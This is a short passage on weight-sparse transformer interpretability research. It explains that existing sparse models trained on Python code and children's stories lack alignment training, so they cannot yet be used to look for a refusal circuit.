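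Weight-sparse transformers are trained without concept labels, so they could in principle reveal a mechanism that nobody designed. But OpenAI's models learned from Python code and Drori's from children's stories, and neither group gave its models alignment training. Researchers could look for a refusal circuit only in a sparse model that had learned to understand requests and refuse some of them.
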